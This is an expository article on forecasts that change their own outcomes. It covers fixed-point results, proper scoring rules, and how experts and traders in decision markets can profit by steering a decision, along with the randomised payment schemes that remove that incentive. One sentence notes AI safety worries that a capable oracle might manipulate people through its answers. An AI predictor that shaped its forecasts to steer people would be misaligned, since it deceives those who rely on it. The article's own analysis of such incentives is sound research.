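# Forecasts that change their own outcomes: three separate literatures and the citations missing between them

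## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

Forecasts about people can change what they predict, because people may read them and act on them, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. Negotiators use inflation estimates when setting wages, voters see polls before election day, and a newspaper story about a troubled bank can lead depositors to withdraw their money. Researchers call this influence of a prediction on its own target *performativity*. It complicates what counts as a good forecast, since a forecaster who wants to be right has to account for the effects of her own announcement.

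In *The Predictability of Social Events*, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) separated private predictions, which stay with the forecaster and have no effect on events, from public ones, which reach people who can respond to them. Their response may make the prediction more or less likely to come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give an everyday example of each effect. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to the route and fill it, so the prediction is self-defeating. Real forecasts presumably often have weaker effects. For example, a poll may bring the leading candidate a few extra votes without deciding the election.

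Either kind of influence also makes it unreliable to test a theory in the usual way, by checking whether its predictions come true. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a false prediction may pass this test because people acted on it, and a correct one may fail because people reacted against it.

### Morgenstern's objection and the answer of 1954

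Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, thought the problem was fatal to economic forecasting. As a young economist he spent a year at Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service was forecasting business conditions from a set of indices, its "ABC curves". Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, a history of the early American forecasters, describes two objections in Morgenstern's book *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928). The first was that an economy is too complex to show regular patterns. The second would apply even to a forecaster who understood the economy perfectly, because any widely accepted forecast, Morgenstern wrote, "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

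Morgenstern illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, two evenly matched opponents who each try to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too. A forecaster and her public face a similar problem. She announces a price, producers adjust their plans, and the price moves away from the announced figure. She can foresee the adjustment and announce a corrected figure, but the producers will adjust to that one as well. Morgenstern thought the problem gets worse with more than two parties. *From Austroliberalism to Anschluss* (Leonard, 2006), a history of the Viennese economists, describes his thesis as denying that economic prediction is possible at all. In a later summary, quoted in MacTutor's biography *Oskar Morgenstern*, he put it a little more mildly, referring to "virtual impossibilities".

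The argument shows only that a forecaster who keeps correcting her figure may never finish, which does not establish its conclusion that no correct figure exists. Grunberg and Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate paper the same year, looked for the correct figure directly. They may not have been responding to Morgenstern. Palacio-Vera reads both papers as replies to the debate that the sociologist Robert Merton opened in 1948 with his work on self-fulfilling prophecies. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), Simon wrote that he had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek.

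Grunberg and Modigliani modeled the market for a typical commodity, in which the price depends on what suppliers expect it to be, and their expectations depend on the forecast they have heard. The actual price is therefore a function of the forecast price, and a public forecast is correct when the two are equal. Simon treated elections in the same way. Some voters switch to the candidate leading in the polls (the bandwagon effect) and others to the one behind (the underdog effect), so publishing a forecast shifts the vote. He looked for a forecast that equals the vote it produces.

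Let p be the published probability of some event, and let the *response function* f(p) be the event's true probability once p is public. If the forecast has no influence, f is constant. A *fixed point* is a forecast for which f(p) = p, which means that it is still correct after publication. At least one fixed point exists if f is continuous, so that its graph has no jumps. To prove this, let g(p) = f(p) − p. Since f(p) is always between 0 and 1, g(0) = f(0) cannot be negative and g(1) = f(1) − 1 cannot be positive. Because g is also continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that g(p) = 0 for some p from 0 to 1, and that p is a fixed point. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the 1954 papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea to more dimensions.

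Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the serious difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. In principle, someone who can work out what would happen without an announcement can also publish a forecast that proves correct. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) traces John Muth's 1961 paper on rational expectations to this result. Rational expectations is the assumption that people inside an economic model forecast as well as the model allows.

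### What the theorem leaves open

A fixed point need not be the only one. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank, while its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Their response function is

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

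which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The newspaper can announce a 10 per cent chance of a run and be right, or announce 90 per cent and be equally right, with very different consequences for the bank. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one announcement to the other.

The response function f cannot have two fixed points if a change in the forecast always moves the true probability by less than the change itself. At a fixed point the true probability equals the forecast, so moving the forecast from one fixed point to another would move the true probability by exactly the same amount. A straight-line response function meets this condition when its slope lies between −1 and 1.

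The proof also does not tell the forecaster how to find the figure. She needs to know f, and Palacio-Vera observes that in Grunberg and Modigliani's market this means knowing every equation of the model, including how far suppliers will believe her. A public that half believes the forecast has a different response function from one that believes it fully, so the correct forecast is different too. Palacio-Vera also doubts that private prediction is always the real obstacle. In his own model, a correct public forecast can exist even where a correct private one does not, if nearly everyone does what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and the public fully believes the forecaster. The obstacle is then her credibility. Jordan had earlier found another limit in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), using a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. In that model, a statistically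 correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

The condition that matters most is continuity. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows what happens without it, using a stylised case from the Covid pandemic. In the example, a government reads a forecast p of a surge in infections. If p is above one half, the government acts and prevents the surge. Otherwise it does nothing and the surge comes. The response function f therefore equals 1 for every forecast up to one half and 0 for every forecast above it. Morgenstern was right in this case, since no forecast is correct when the graph of f jumps across the line f(p) = p without touching it.

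Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that such jumps occur whenever people act on a threshold, as when physicians treat every patient whose predicted risk of disease exceeds a set level, and that schools often use predictions in the same way. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* reports that the sociologist Richard Henshel thought continuous reactions so unlike real social behaviour that the 1954 theorem would rarely apply. In a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, John Barrow objected to Simon's proof, arguing that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things such as choices.

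Barrow's objection has more force when a forecast is addressed to a single decision maker with a known threshold than when it is addressed to a large and varied public, for which the theorem is still a fair guide. Each voter's choice is discrete, and so is a count of votes, but the probability of an outcome can still vary smoothly with the forecast. Suppose that a patient will fall ill unless treated, that treatment always works, and that the patient will see one doctor chosen at random from a hundred, each with a different threshold for treating. As the published risk rises, the patient's chance of falling ill goes down in steps of one percentage point, whereas with a single doctor it would drop from 1 to 0 in one step. An exactly correct forecast may still not exist, but some forecast will be off by no more than one point.

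Perdomo has shown that continuity is unnecessary if the forecaster may randomise. In the Covid case, she could toss a coin and announce 0.50 on heads and 0.51 on tails. The surge would then come half the time, and her average forecast would be 0.505. Her forecasts would be accurate on average but of limited use to anyone who hears them, because the surge comes every time she says 0.50 and never when she says 0.51.

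### Paying for an honest forecast

So far we have assumed that the forecaster only wants to be right. In practice somebody usually pays her, and how she is paid may affect what she reports. We call the person or system that makes the forecast the *expert*, and the party that pays for it and may act on it the *principal*. The principal cannot see what the expert believes, only the expert's report p and, later, whether the event happened.

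One obvious way to pay forecasters gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose an expert reports a probability p of rain, and the principal pays her p if it rains and 1 − p if it stays dry. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.6, her expected payment is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p. This is highest at p = 1, so she does best by reporting that rain is certain.

A *strictly proper scoring rule* is a payment that removes this temptation: the expert's expected score is highest when she reports exactly what she believes, and lower for any other report, provided the report cannot affect the outcome. One such rule is the quadratic score. In the form that Oesterheld and colleagues use, it takes twice the probability that the expert gave to what actually happened and subtracts the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in her forecast. For an event that either happens or does not, the payments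 are

2p − p² − (1 − p)² if it happens, and 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² if it does not.

The table gives the results for the same expert, who still believes that the chance of rain is 0.6.

| Reported chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
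| 0.8 | 0.92 | −0.28 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

Exaggeration brings a higher score if it rains, but the possible loss on a dry day more than cancels the gain. The same holds for any belief. If the expert thinks the true probability is q, a little algebra turns her expected score into

q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

Her report appears only in the last term, which penalises the distance between her report and her belief and is zero only when p = q. Many other rules are also strictly proper, including the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. With its sign reversed, this score is the loss that developers minimise when they train large language models.

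All of this algebra assumes that q stays fixed while p varies. That is safe for rain, which doesn't depend on the forecast. But if the forecast is public and people respond to it in ways that affect the outcome, then q = f(p), and changing p also changes q.

### A small example, and three questions

A concert makes a convenient case of mild influence. A well-known critic publishes the probability p that it will sell out, and a confident forecast draws in some extra buyers. Let the true probability after publication be

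f(p) = 0.525 + 0.25p.

If she publishes 0, the chance of a full house is 0.525, and if she publishes 1, it is 0.775. Her forecast changes the chance but never makes a full house certain or impossible. A correct forecast p must equal the chance it produces, so p = 0.525 + 0.25p. Subtracting 0.25p from both sides gives 0.75p = 0.525, so the only fixed point is p = 0.70.

An accurate public forecast of the concert therefore exists, but the forecaster may have no reason to give it. Three research communities have approached this problem in different ways. Economists and computer scientists design *decision markets*, in which traders forecast what would follow from each available action and the final prices guide the choice. Mainly between 2010 and 2014, they asked how to pay advisers so that they stay honest when the decision maker acts on their advice. Since 2020, machine-learning researchers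 working on performative prediction have asked how to train a model when using it changes the data it has to predict. AI safety researchers, who had considered building powerful systems as *oracles* that only answer questions or make forecasts, asked how to keep a very capable predictor from manipulating people through its answers.

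## An adviser who gains by recommending the worse action

The critic in the concert example changes the odds of an event that will take place anyway. A forecast has more power when someone uses it to choose between actions. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, give the example of a television channel that has one free slot and wants ten million viewers. The channel asks how likely each of two new shows is to reach that figure, and airs the one with the better forecast. Nobody will learn how the other show would have done, so the channel can check only one of the two forecasts, and the forecasts determine which one.

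### Hanson's decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Policy Markets*, a web page of April 1996, proposed getting such forecasts from bettors. In his example, people would bet on whether the United States would go to war, and the organiser would call off all the bets if Bill Clinton lost that year's presidential election. The price of these bets estimates the probability of war if Clinton wins. The price in a matching market, where the bets stand only if he loses, estimates the probability of war without him. Voters could compare the two prices to see whether traders think his election makes war more or less likely.

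Hanson named the idea "decision markets" in a 1999 article. According to *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), he suggested running one market for each available action and voiding the markets for the actions not taken, but did not analyse the traders' incentives. In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson still expects more from this proposal than from any of his others. He writes that organisations were long unwilling to try it because their decision making is usually political, and that trials have begun only in the last few years.

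Voiding bets on a rejected action is a natural choice, since nobody can observe how the action would have turned out. But it means that a trader risks nothing by misstating the prospects of an action that the principal will reject.

A different weakness of these markets has received more public debate. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, discusses an experiment with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads. The organiser reveals the truth about B a day before the markets close, then flips whichever coin has the higher price and cancels the bets on the other. Before the announcement A is slightly the better coin, yet people priced B far above it. They were right, because the organiser would flip B only if it turned out to always land heads. Hanson's answer is to keep new information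 from arriving between the pricing and the decision. That would not fix the problem in the rest of this section, which comes from a trader's power over the decision itself.

### One expert and two shows

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm were the first to formalise that problem, in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), according to *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017). Othman and Sandholm began with a single expert and a principal who must choose among several actions, each of which can succeed or fail. The expert reports a probability of success for every action. The principal turns this report into a choice using a *decision rule* that the expert knows in advance. Once the outcome of the chosen action is known, the principal pays the expert according to a scoring rule. The expert cares which action the principal takes only because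 it affects her payment.

The most natural decision rule, called the max rule, is to take the action with the highest forecast. Suppose the channel uses it to choose between a drama and a quiz show, and the expert believes that the drama has a 0.5 chance of success and the quiz a 0.25 chance. The channel pays her the base-10 logarithmic score plus 1. Adding the same amount to every payment doesn't change incentives.

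If she is honest, the channel airs the drama. She gave success and failure 0.5 each, so she receives 1 + log 0.5, or about 0.70, in either case. Suppose instead that she reports 0.2 for the drama and gives her true forecast of 0.25 for the quiz. The channel airs the quiz, and her expected payment is

0.25 (1 + log 0.25) + 0.75 (1 + log 0.75) ≈ 0.756.

So she gains about 0.06 by lying, and the channel's chance of a hit falls from a half to a quarter. Nobody can catch her, because her only false statement is about a show that never airs.

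The logarithmic score rewards her for giving a high probability to whatever happens, and she can do this more often with the quiz, which will probably fail, than with the drama, which could go either way. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), a later paper that retells the example, describes the expert as steering the principal towards the action with the lower variance. She would expect to earn even more from a show that was almost certain to flop. If its success probability were 0.01, an honest forecast would have an expected payment of about 0.98, compared with 0.86 for a show with a 0.9 chance of success.

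### Why no payment makes every forecast honest

One might hope that a cleverer scoring rule would make the expert tell the truth about both shows. Othman and Sandholm proved that none can, as long as the decision rule is deterministic, meaning that each report leads to one definite action. (A principal who is willing to choose partly at random can escape the result.)

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose each show has three possible forecasts, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which gives nine possible reports. The decision rule picks one of the two shows for each report, so it must pick one of them, say the drama, at least five times. The drama has only three possible forecasts, so two of these reports, P and Q, must give it the same forecast and differ only in their forecast for the quiz.

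Suppose one expert believes P and another believes Q. Both reports put the drama on air, and the experts agree about the drama, so they also agree on the expected payment for each report. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, each expert would expect more from submitting their own belief than from submitting the other's. That is impossible if they agree on what each report will earn. The argument works for any number of actions above one, however the payments depend on the report.

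### A weaker standard that one expert can meet

The principal may not need the truth about every action. Othman and Sandholm called a scoring rule *quasi-strictly proper* if an honest report is always among the expert's best, and every best report is truthful about the action the principal takes. The expert may still misstate the prospects of the other actions. Chen and Kash adjusted the definition slightly to deal with ties. Suppose the expert believes that both shows have a 0.5 chance but reports 0.4 for one. The channel airs the other, which she reported truthfully, so she loses nothing. The original definition counted this as a failure of the scoring rule, but the adjusted one allows it.

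Even this standard rules out most familiar scores under the max rule. Let h(q) be the expected payment to an expert who truthfully reports that the chosen action will succeed with probability q. For the principal to get the best action, h must rise with q. If h(a) ≥ h(b) for some a < b, an expert who believes that one show has chance a of success and the other chance b can report a truthfully for the worse show and something below a for the better one. The channel then airs the worse show, and the expert loses nothing.

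A symmetric score cannot satisfy this condition. A score is symmetric if it treats success and failure alike, so an expert who gives success a 0.9 chance and sees a success is paid the same as one who gives failure a 0.9 chance and sees a failure. An honest expert therefore expects the same payment from an action with a 0.25 chance of success as from one with a 0.75 chance. If the score is also strictly proper, her expected payment h is a strictly convex function of the chance of success, so its graph curves upwards and is lowest at 0.5. So she expects the least from an action with even odds, and if she believes that one show has a 0.5 chance of success and the other 0.25, she will recommend the worse one. According to Teschner and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm found that the asymmetric scores already in the literature failed as well.

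They therefore constructed one that works. If the expert reports p for the action that the principal takes, she receives

1 − (p − 1)² if it succeeds, and −p² if it fails.

To check it, suppose she believes that the true probability is q. Her expected payment is q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p², which simplifies to

q² − (p − q)².

She does best to report p = q, as under the quadratic score, and her expected score is then q², which rises with q as required. In the example, she now expects 0.25 if she is honest and at most 0.0625 if she steers the channel to the quiz. The table compares this rule with the logarithmic score for an honest forecast of the action taken.

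| True chance of success | Expected payment, logarithmic score plus 1 | Expected payment, Othman and Sandholm's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.976 | 0.0001 |
| 0.10 | 0.859 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.756 | 0.0625 |
| 0.50 | 0.699 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.756 | 0.5625 |
| 0.90 | 0.859 | 0.81 |

The rule is closely related to the quadratic score, under which an honest expert expects q² + (1 − q)². The new rule in effect drops the (1 − q)² term, which rewards her for foreseeing failure. Chen and Kash explain where such rules come from. The two payments are the heights of the tangent to the curve x² at x = p, which are 1 − (p − 1)² at x = 1 and −p² at x = 0. An expert who believes q and reports p expects the height of the tangent at x = q. The tangent lies below the curve except at x = p, so she does best by reporting q. Other strictly convex, rising curves also give rules that work.

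Othman and Sandholm's results also required the principal's decision rule, if deterministic, to switch between actions only where their forecasts were equal. Suppose the channel prefers dramas and will air the quiz only if its forecast is at least 0.1 higher. An expert believes that the drama has a 0.50 chance and the quiz 0.59. If she reports this honestly, the drama airs and she expects a payment of 0.25. If she marks the drama down to 0.49, the quiz airs and she expects 0.59², or about 0.35. Chen and Kash removed this restriction by letting the payments depend on the action as well as the outcome. The channel could then use (x + 0.1)² as the curve for the drama and keep x² for the quiz, so that the expert's preference would switch exactly where the channel's does.

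With one expert, then, the principal can get the best action and an honest forecast of its result, but the expert's forecasts for the rejected actions may be worthless. If she believes the drama has a 0.8 chance and the quiz 0.75, she earns just as much by reporting 0.1 for the quiz as by reporting 0.75. A channel that later had to replace the drama could not rely on her figure for the quiz.

### Why the repair fails in a market

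A market instead pays each trader the score of her new forecast minus the score of the forecast she replaced, so the principal pays only for improvements. In an ordinary prediction market the subtraction is harmless, because the trader cannot affect the old forecast's score. In a decision market her trade may change which action the principal takes, and therefore which old forecast's score is subtracted.

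The algebra shows how much damage this does. Suppose a trader moves the forecast for the action that the principal finally takes from p to r, and its true chance of success is q. Under Othman and Sandholm's rule the new forecast has an expected score of q² − (r − q)² and the old one q² − (p − q)². Her expected payment is the difference,

(p − q)² − (r − q)².

The q² term, which gave the single expert the only reason to prefer the better action, has cancelled out. The trader is paid only for reducing an error, so she wants the principal to take the action whose price was most wrong.

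In Othman and Sandholm's example the true chances are 0.8 for one action and 0.75 for the other. Call them the drama and the quiz again. The market has the drama right at 0.80 but prices the quiz at only 0.20. Traders buy shares that pay 1 if the show succeeds, and they get their money back if the channel doesn't air it. The price of a share rises steadily as people buy, by 0.01 for every hundredth of a share. (This gives exactly half the payments in the formula above, so the incentives are the same.)

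The last trader before the market closes knows both true chances. She earns nothing if she corrects the quiz's price to 0.75, because the channel then airs the drama and her trade is void. If she pushes the price on to 0.81, the channel airs the quiz. She then holds 0.61 shares, bought at an average price of 0.505 and worth 0.75 each to her, so her expected profit is about 0.15. Chen and Kash retell the example with the quiz starting at 0.30 and repeat the profit of 0.15, although the payments they state would give her about 0.20.

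She doesn't need to be the last trader. If later trading brings the drama back, she gets a refund, and if the quiz goes ahead, she expects a profit. A later trader with the same knowledge has no reason to undo what she did, because lowering the quiz to its true value would put the drama on air, and the correction would then pay nothing. Chen and Kash conclude that the market can get stuck at the wrong prices. A later trader could make a tiny profit by lowering the quiz to just above 0.80, but the channel would still air the wrong show.

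Changing the scoring rule can't prevent this under the max rule. Under any strictly proper score whose payments vary smoothly with the forecast, a trader would earn a definite profit for correcting the quiz's price to its true value if the channel then aired it. Raising the price slightly further reduces that profit only a little. So whenever the drama is better by a small enough margin, she profits by overpricing the quiz. Othman and Sandholm therefore looked for the scoring rules that minimize this incentive.

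When prices rise steadily, as in the example, the harm from overpricing has a simple bound. The trader must push the quiz's price above the true value of the drama, and she profits only if that price is closer to the quiz's true value than the market's price was when she arrived. The drama's real advantage must therefore be smaller than the amount by which the market had underpriced the quiz. In the example, the advantage is 0.05 and the underpricing is 0.55. If the market had already priced the quiz at 0.72, she would have lost money by overpricing it. The channel's loss can never exceed 0.5, and it comes near that only if the quiz has an even chance of success, the drama is nearly certain to succeed, and the market had given the quiz no chance.

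This bound does not cover a trader who talks down the better action instead. Chen and colleagues describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's true chance is 1/3. Wind is the better investment, but she would earn nothing by saying so. She claims that wind has no chance, corrects solar's chance to 1/3, and expects to earn 2/9 when the company invests in solar.

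Here a trader can gain a very small profit by causing a very bad decision. Suppose the drama has a 0.8 chance of being a hit and the market prices it correctly, while the quiz has a 0.25 chance and a price of 0.20. The last trader can sell the drama down to 0.24 and raise the quiz to 0.25. She expects to make about 0.001, and the channel picks the quiz over a drama that would probably have been a hit. But she has to be sure that nobody will trade after her, because anyone who restored the drama to 0.80 would make about 0.16 at her expense.

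### Manipulation in the laboratory

Teschner and colleagues tested whether people behave this way, using American workers from an online job platform. A principal wanted to draw a black ball from one of two urns. Each urn held 100 balls, either 32 or 68 of them black. Participants knew the numbers and traded for eight rounds in two markets, one for each urn. In some versions the principal drew from the urn with the higher final price and voided the other market.

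Participants manipulated prices when they traded alone and the prices settled or nearly settled the decision. When the researchers added one other trader, the manipulation disappeared. They concluded that the problem may not matter much in practice.

Their result is consistent with the weakness of talking down the better action, which is that another trader can punish it. It is poor evidence about overpricing, because two urns in this design were either equally good or 36 points apart. With the better urn correctly priced at 0.68, overpricing the other urn would have been profitable only if that urn's price had started below about 0.07. (This figure differs from the earlier bound because the researchers used a logarithmic market.) The experiments therefore barely tested the case in Othman and Sandholm's example, where two actions are almost equally good and the market has badly underpriced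 one of them. The stakes were also low, at around $2.50 for a session of about 15 minutes.

### When a trader who knows the truth stays silent

All these markets forecast what would happen under each action. A principal might prefer the simpler option of running one ordinary market on whether the project will succeed and stepping in if the price looks bad. Othman and Sandholm showed that a rational trader may then refuse to trade at all.

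Suppose the channel has already chosen the drama and opens a market on whether it will reach ten million viewers. The price stands at 0.50. If it closes below 0.50, the channel will pay for a large advertising campaign. Otherwise it will do nothing. One trader learns that test audiences disliked the show. She knows that its chance of reaching ten million viewers is 0.2 without the campaign and 0.9 with it.

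Her information is bad news, so she would normally sell. But any sale takes the price below 0.50 and triggers the campaign, so she would be selling shares for less than 0.50 that will probably pay out. If she sold down to 0.20, her expected loss would be about 0.17. If she buys, there is no campaign, and she has paid more than 0.50 for shares worth 0.20. Every trade loses money, so she doesn't trade. The price stays at 0.50, and the channel airs the show without the campaign it needed.

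As in the Covid example, no forecast is correct here, because the true probability jumps when the price crosses the threshold. A higher opening price would not help either. If the price opened at 0.60, she could profit by selling down to 0.50, but she would stop there, and the channel would still see no reason to act. Hanson's design at least uses separate forecasts for success with the campaign and without it. Both have correct values, 0.9 and 0.2, although the last trader may still gain by misreporting them.

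## Random choice as the price of honest advice

Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result applies when forecasts fully determine the principal's decision. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues showed that a principal can give every trader in a decision market a reason to be honest by choosing partly at random, and that this randomness is necessary.

In the solar and wind example, the last trader earned nothing by honestly correcting solar's chance to 1/3. She could expect to earn 2/9 if she also claimed that wind had no chance, when its true chance was 2/5, better than solar's. To remove this incentive to lie, Chen and her co-authors used a *decision scoring rule*, in which the payment can also depend on which action the principal took and how likely the principal was to take it.

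### Why every action needs a chance

A decision rule has *full support* if every action has some chance of being taken, whatever the final forecasts are. The proof that a market needs full support extends Othman and Sandholm's argument about two experts who disagree only about the rejected show. If solar has no chance of being chosen at the final prices, two traders who disagree only about solar expect the same payment for any given report, so honest reporting cannot be the single best strategy for both, however the payments are calculated.

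With a single expert there is a small exception, because her own report determines which actions the principal rules out. Chen and Kash describe a principal who picks each action with a probability proportional to its forecast, so that forecasts of 0.6 and 0.2 lead to probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. Only a forecast of exactly zero excludes an action, and they found a payment that makes honesty the expert's single best policy even though actions can be excluded. In their 2014 article, Chen and colleagues proved that such exceptions are of little use, because any forecast that excludes an action is arbitrarily close to one that leaves every action some chance.

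### Dividing by the probability

Random choice alone does not ensure honest forecasts in a market. Chen and Kash tried the same proportional rule there, with prices of 0.8 and 0.7 and a trader who agreed with both. Honesty would mean leaving the prices alone, but she maximizes her expected profit, at 0.005, by moving both to 0.75. Her profit is the score of her forecast minus the score of the old one. Her trade makes the company slightly more likely to take the weaker action, which lowers the old forecast's expected score more than her own. The next trader with the same beliefs would leave the prices at 0.75, where they no longer show which action is better. Chen and Kash left open whether any random rule would work in a market.

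The answer came later the same year. The principal takes any strictly proper score and divides it by the probability with which she chose the action. Let φ be the company's probability of choosing solar, so that it chooses wind with probability 1 − φ. A trader's expected payment is then

φ × (expected score on solar ÷ φ) + (1 − φ) × (expected score on wind ÷ (1 − φ)),

which is just the expected score on solar plus the expected score on wind. The probabilities have cancelled. She expects to earn as much as she would in two separate prediction markets that both pay out, so she gains nothing by influencing the decision. The expected score of the old forecast no longer depends on her trade either, which makes it harmless to subtract.

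Suppose the company in the example invests in solar 10 per cent of the time and in wind 90 per cent. The honest trader corrects solar to 1/3 and leaves wind alone. Before the division, she gains 2/3 from the correction if solar makes a loss and loses 2/3 if it makes a profit, for an average gain of 2/9. She receives nothing in the nine cases out of ten in which the company picks wind. When it picks solar, it multiplies her score by ten, so she wins or loses 6.67, with an average gain of 20/9. Because that happens a tenth of the time, her expected gain overall is 2/9, the same as she used to get by lying.

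The lie would now lose her about 0.10 on average. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company may well favour solar, but her expected payment for correcting solar is still 2/9, or about 0.22. She expects to lose 0.32 on wind, because the company may still pick it and will then scale up her penalty.

Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who only has time to mark one question on each student's exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will concentrate on those. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and weighting the less likely ones more heavily, so that each student's expected grade is the same as if every question were marked.

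The guarantee covers each trade separately, so someone who trades several times may still mislead the others early and profit later by correcting them, as can happen in an ordinary prediction market.

### What the randomness costs

The company wants to pick solar as rarely as possible, because wind's chance of a profit is 1/15 higher. The table shows how the payments change as the company picks solar less often, with the trader honest in every row.

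| Chance that the company picks solar | Trader's gain or loss if it does | Her expected payment | Company's expected loss in the chance of a profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±1.33 | 0.22 | 3.3 percentage points |
| 10% | ±6.67 | 0.22 | 0.67 points |
| 1% | ±66.7 | 0.22 | 0.067 points |
| 0.1% | ±667 | 0.22 | 0.0067 points |

The company can make the wrong investment as rare as it likes, but the most it might have to pay grows without limit as the probability of that investment shrinks. With a fixed budget, the smallest probability it can afford for each action is the largest possible payment, before scaling, divided by the budget. Here that payment is 2/3, so solar needs a probability of at least 6.7 per cent with a budget of 10, or 0.67 per cent with a budget of 100, and wind can have the rest. With many actions and a small budget, the minimum probabilities may add up to more than 1, and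 then the company cannot afford to run the market.

The trader also bears a risk. In the third row, she has a 1 in 300 chance of losing 66.7, for an expected gain of 0.22. The theory assumes she cares only about her expected gain, but a more cautious trader might reasonably keep her information to herself.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how the company could take over her part of the risk. Traders buy shares, as they would in most prediction markets, but a share in an action that had a 10 per cent chance pays 10 instead of 1 if the company takes that action and the predicted outcome follows. Traders get no refund if the company does something else. They can lose only what they paid, and their expected profit is the same as before. But the company can no longer calculate its largest possible loss in advance, because traders may buy any number of shares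 in an action that it will probably not take. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could carry this risk, which remains as long as the company insists on small probabilities.

### Would anyone keep such a promise?

Once trading has ended, the company has its forecasts and would do better to invest in wind than to choose at random. If traders foresee this, they can again profit by lying about wind. Chen and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 2011. Their example was a manager who must be willing to hire the slower of two software developers, which they called "simply not credible behavior".

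The company can wait until it sees the final prices and then choose any probabilities it likes, provided that none is zero and that it uses the same probabilities to scale the payments. Traders need only trust it to follow these two rules.

That trust is still hard to earn, because outsiders can't tell a company that always meant to invest in wind from one that gave wind a 90 per cent chance and happened to draw it. The company could solve this by publishing the probabilities and holding the draw in public. It could then cheat only by openly ignoring the result, which would ruin its next decision market, though a company that needs only one market has less to lose.

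*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) reports the one substantial field trial in which the organisers kept the promise. They invited social scientists to bet on whether 41 published experiments would give the same result if repeated. The 162 traders knew the decision rule in advance: the researchers would repeat the 12 experiments with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 of the other 17 chosen at random. Each of those 17 therefore had a 2/17 chance of being repeated, so a bet on one of them paid 8.5 times the normal amount if the draw selected it. The researchers repeated all 26, and the original result held up for ten of the top 12, four of the bottom 12 and neither of the two chosen at random. The prices seem to have been informative, although Holzmeister and colleagues call the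 evidence only suggestive.

This promise was easy to keep because repeating an experiment with a middling price is useful in itself, and the random draw filled only 2 of the 26 places. The researchers ran no comparison market without the draw, so we can't tell whether it made anyone more honest. The trial shows that the method is practical when there are many decisions and a poor choice does little harm, but it doesn't answer the objection for a company about to make its largest investment in a decade.

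Experts' uncertainty about one another's reports can sometimes replace the random draw. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) considers a lender who asks people in a community how likely their neighbours are to repay a loan. These recommenders all report at the same time, and the lender then lends to the borrowers with the best combined forecasts. The lender's choice isn't random, but a recommender who doesn't know what the others are reporting must allow that any of the borrowers may get a loan, so she has a reason to be accurate about all of them.

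The lender must still choose the payments carefully. Suppose he has only one recommender, pays her the quadratic score on each loan he makes, and lends whenever her forecast is above 0.6. If she thinks a neighbour has a 0.5 chance of repaying, she would report just over 0.6, because she expects a payment of 0.48 if the loan goes ahead and nothing if it doesn't. York and his co-authors therefore use a score that is lowest at the lender's threshold. They had begun a first trial with 100 farmers in Uganda. The method would presumably work less well in a village where the recommenders discuss their reports beforehand.

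### Asking only for a recommendation

A company that refuses to act at random can instead ask for less information. In their 2014 article, Chen and colleagues consider a company that asks a single expert which action to take and pays her a percentage of the profit. She then wants the same thing as the company, so it can safely follow her advice every time.

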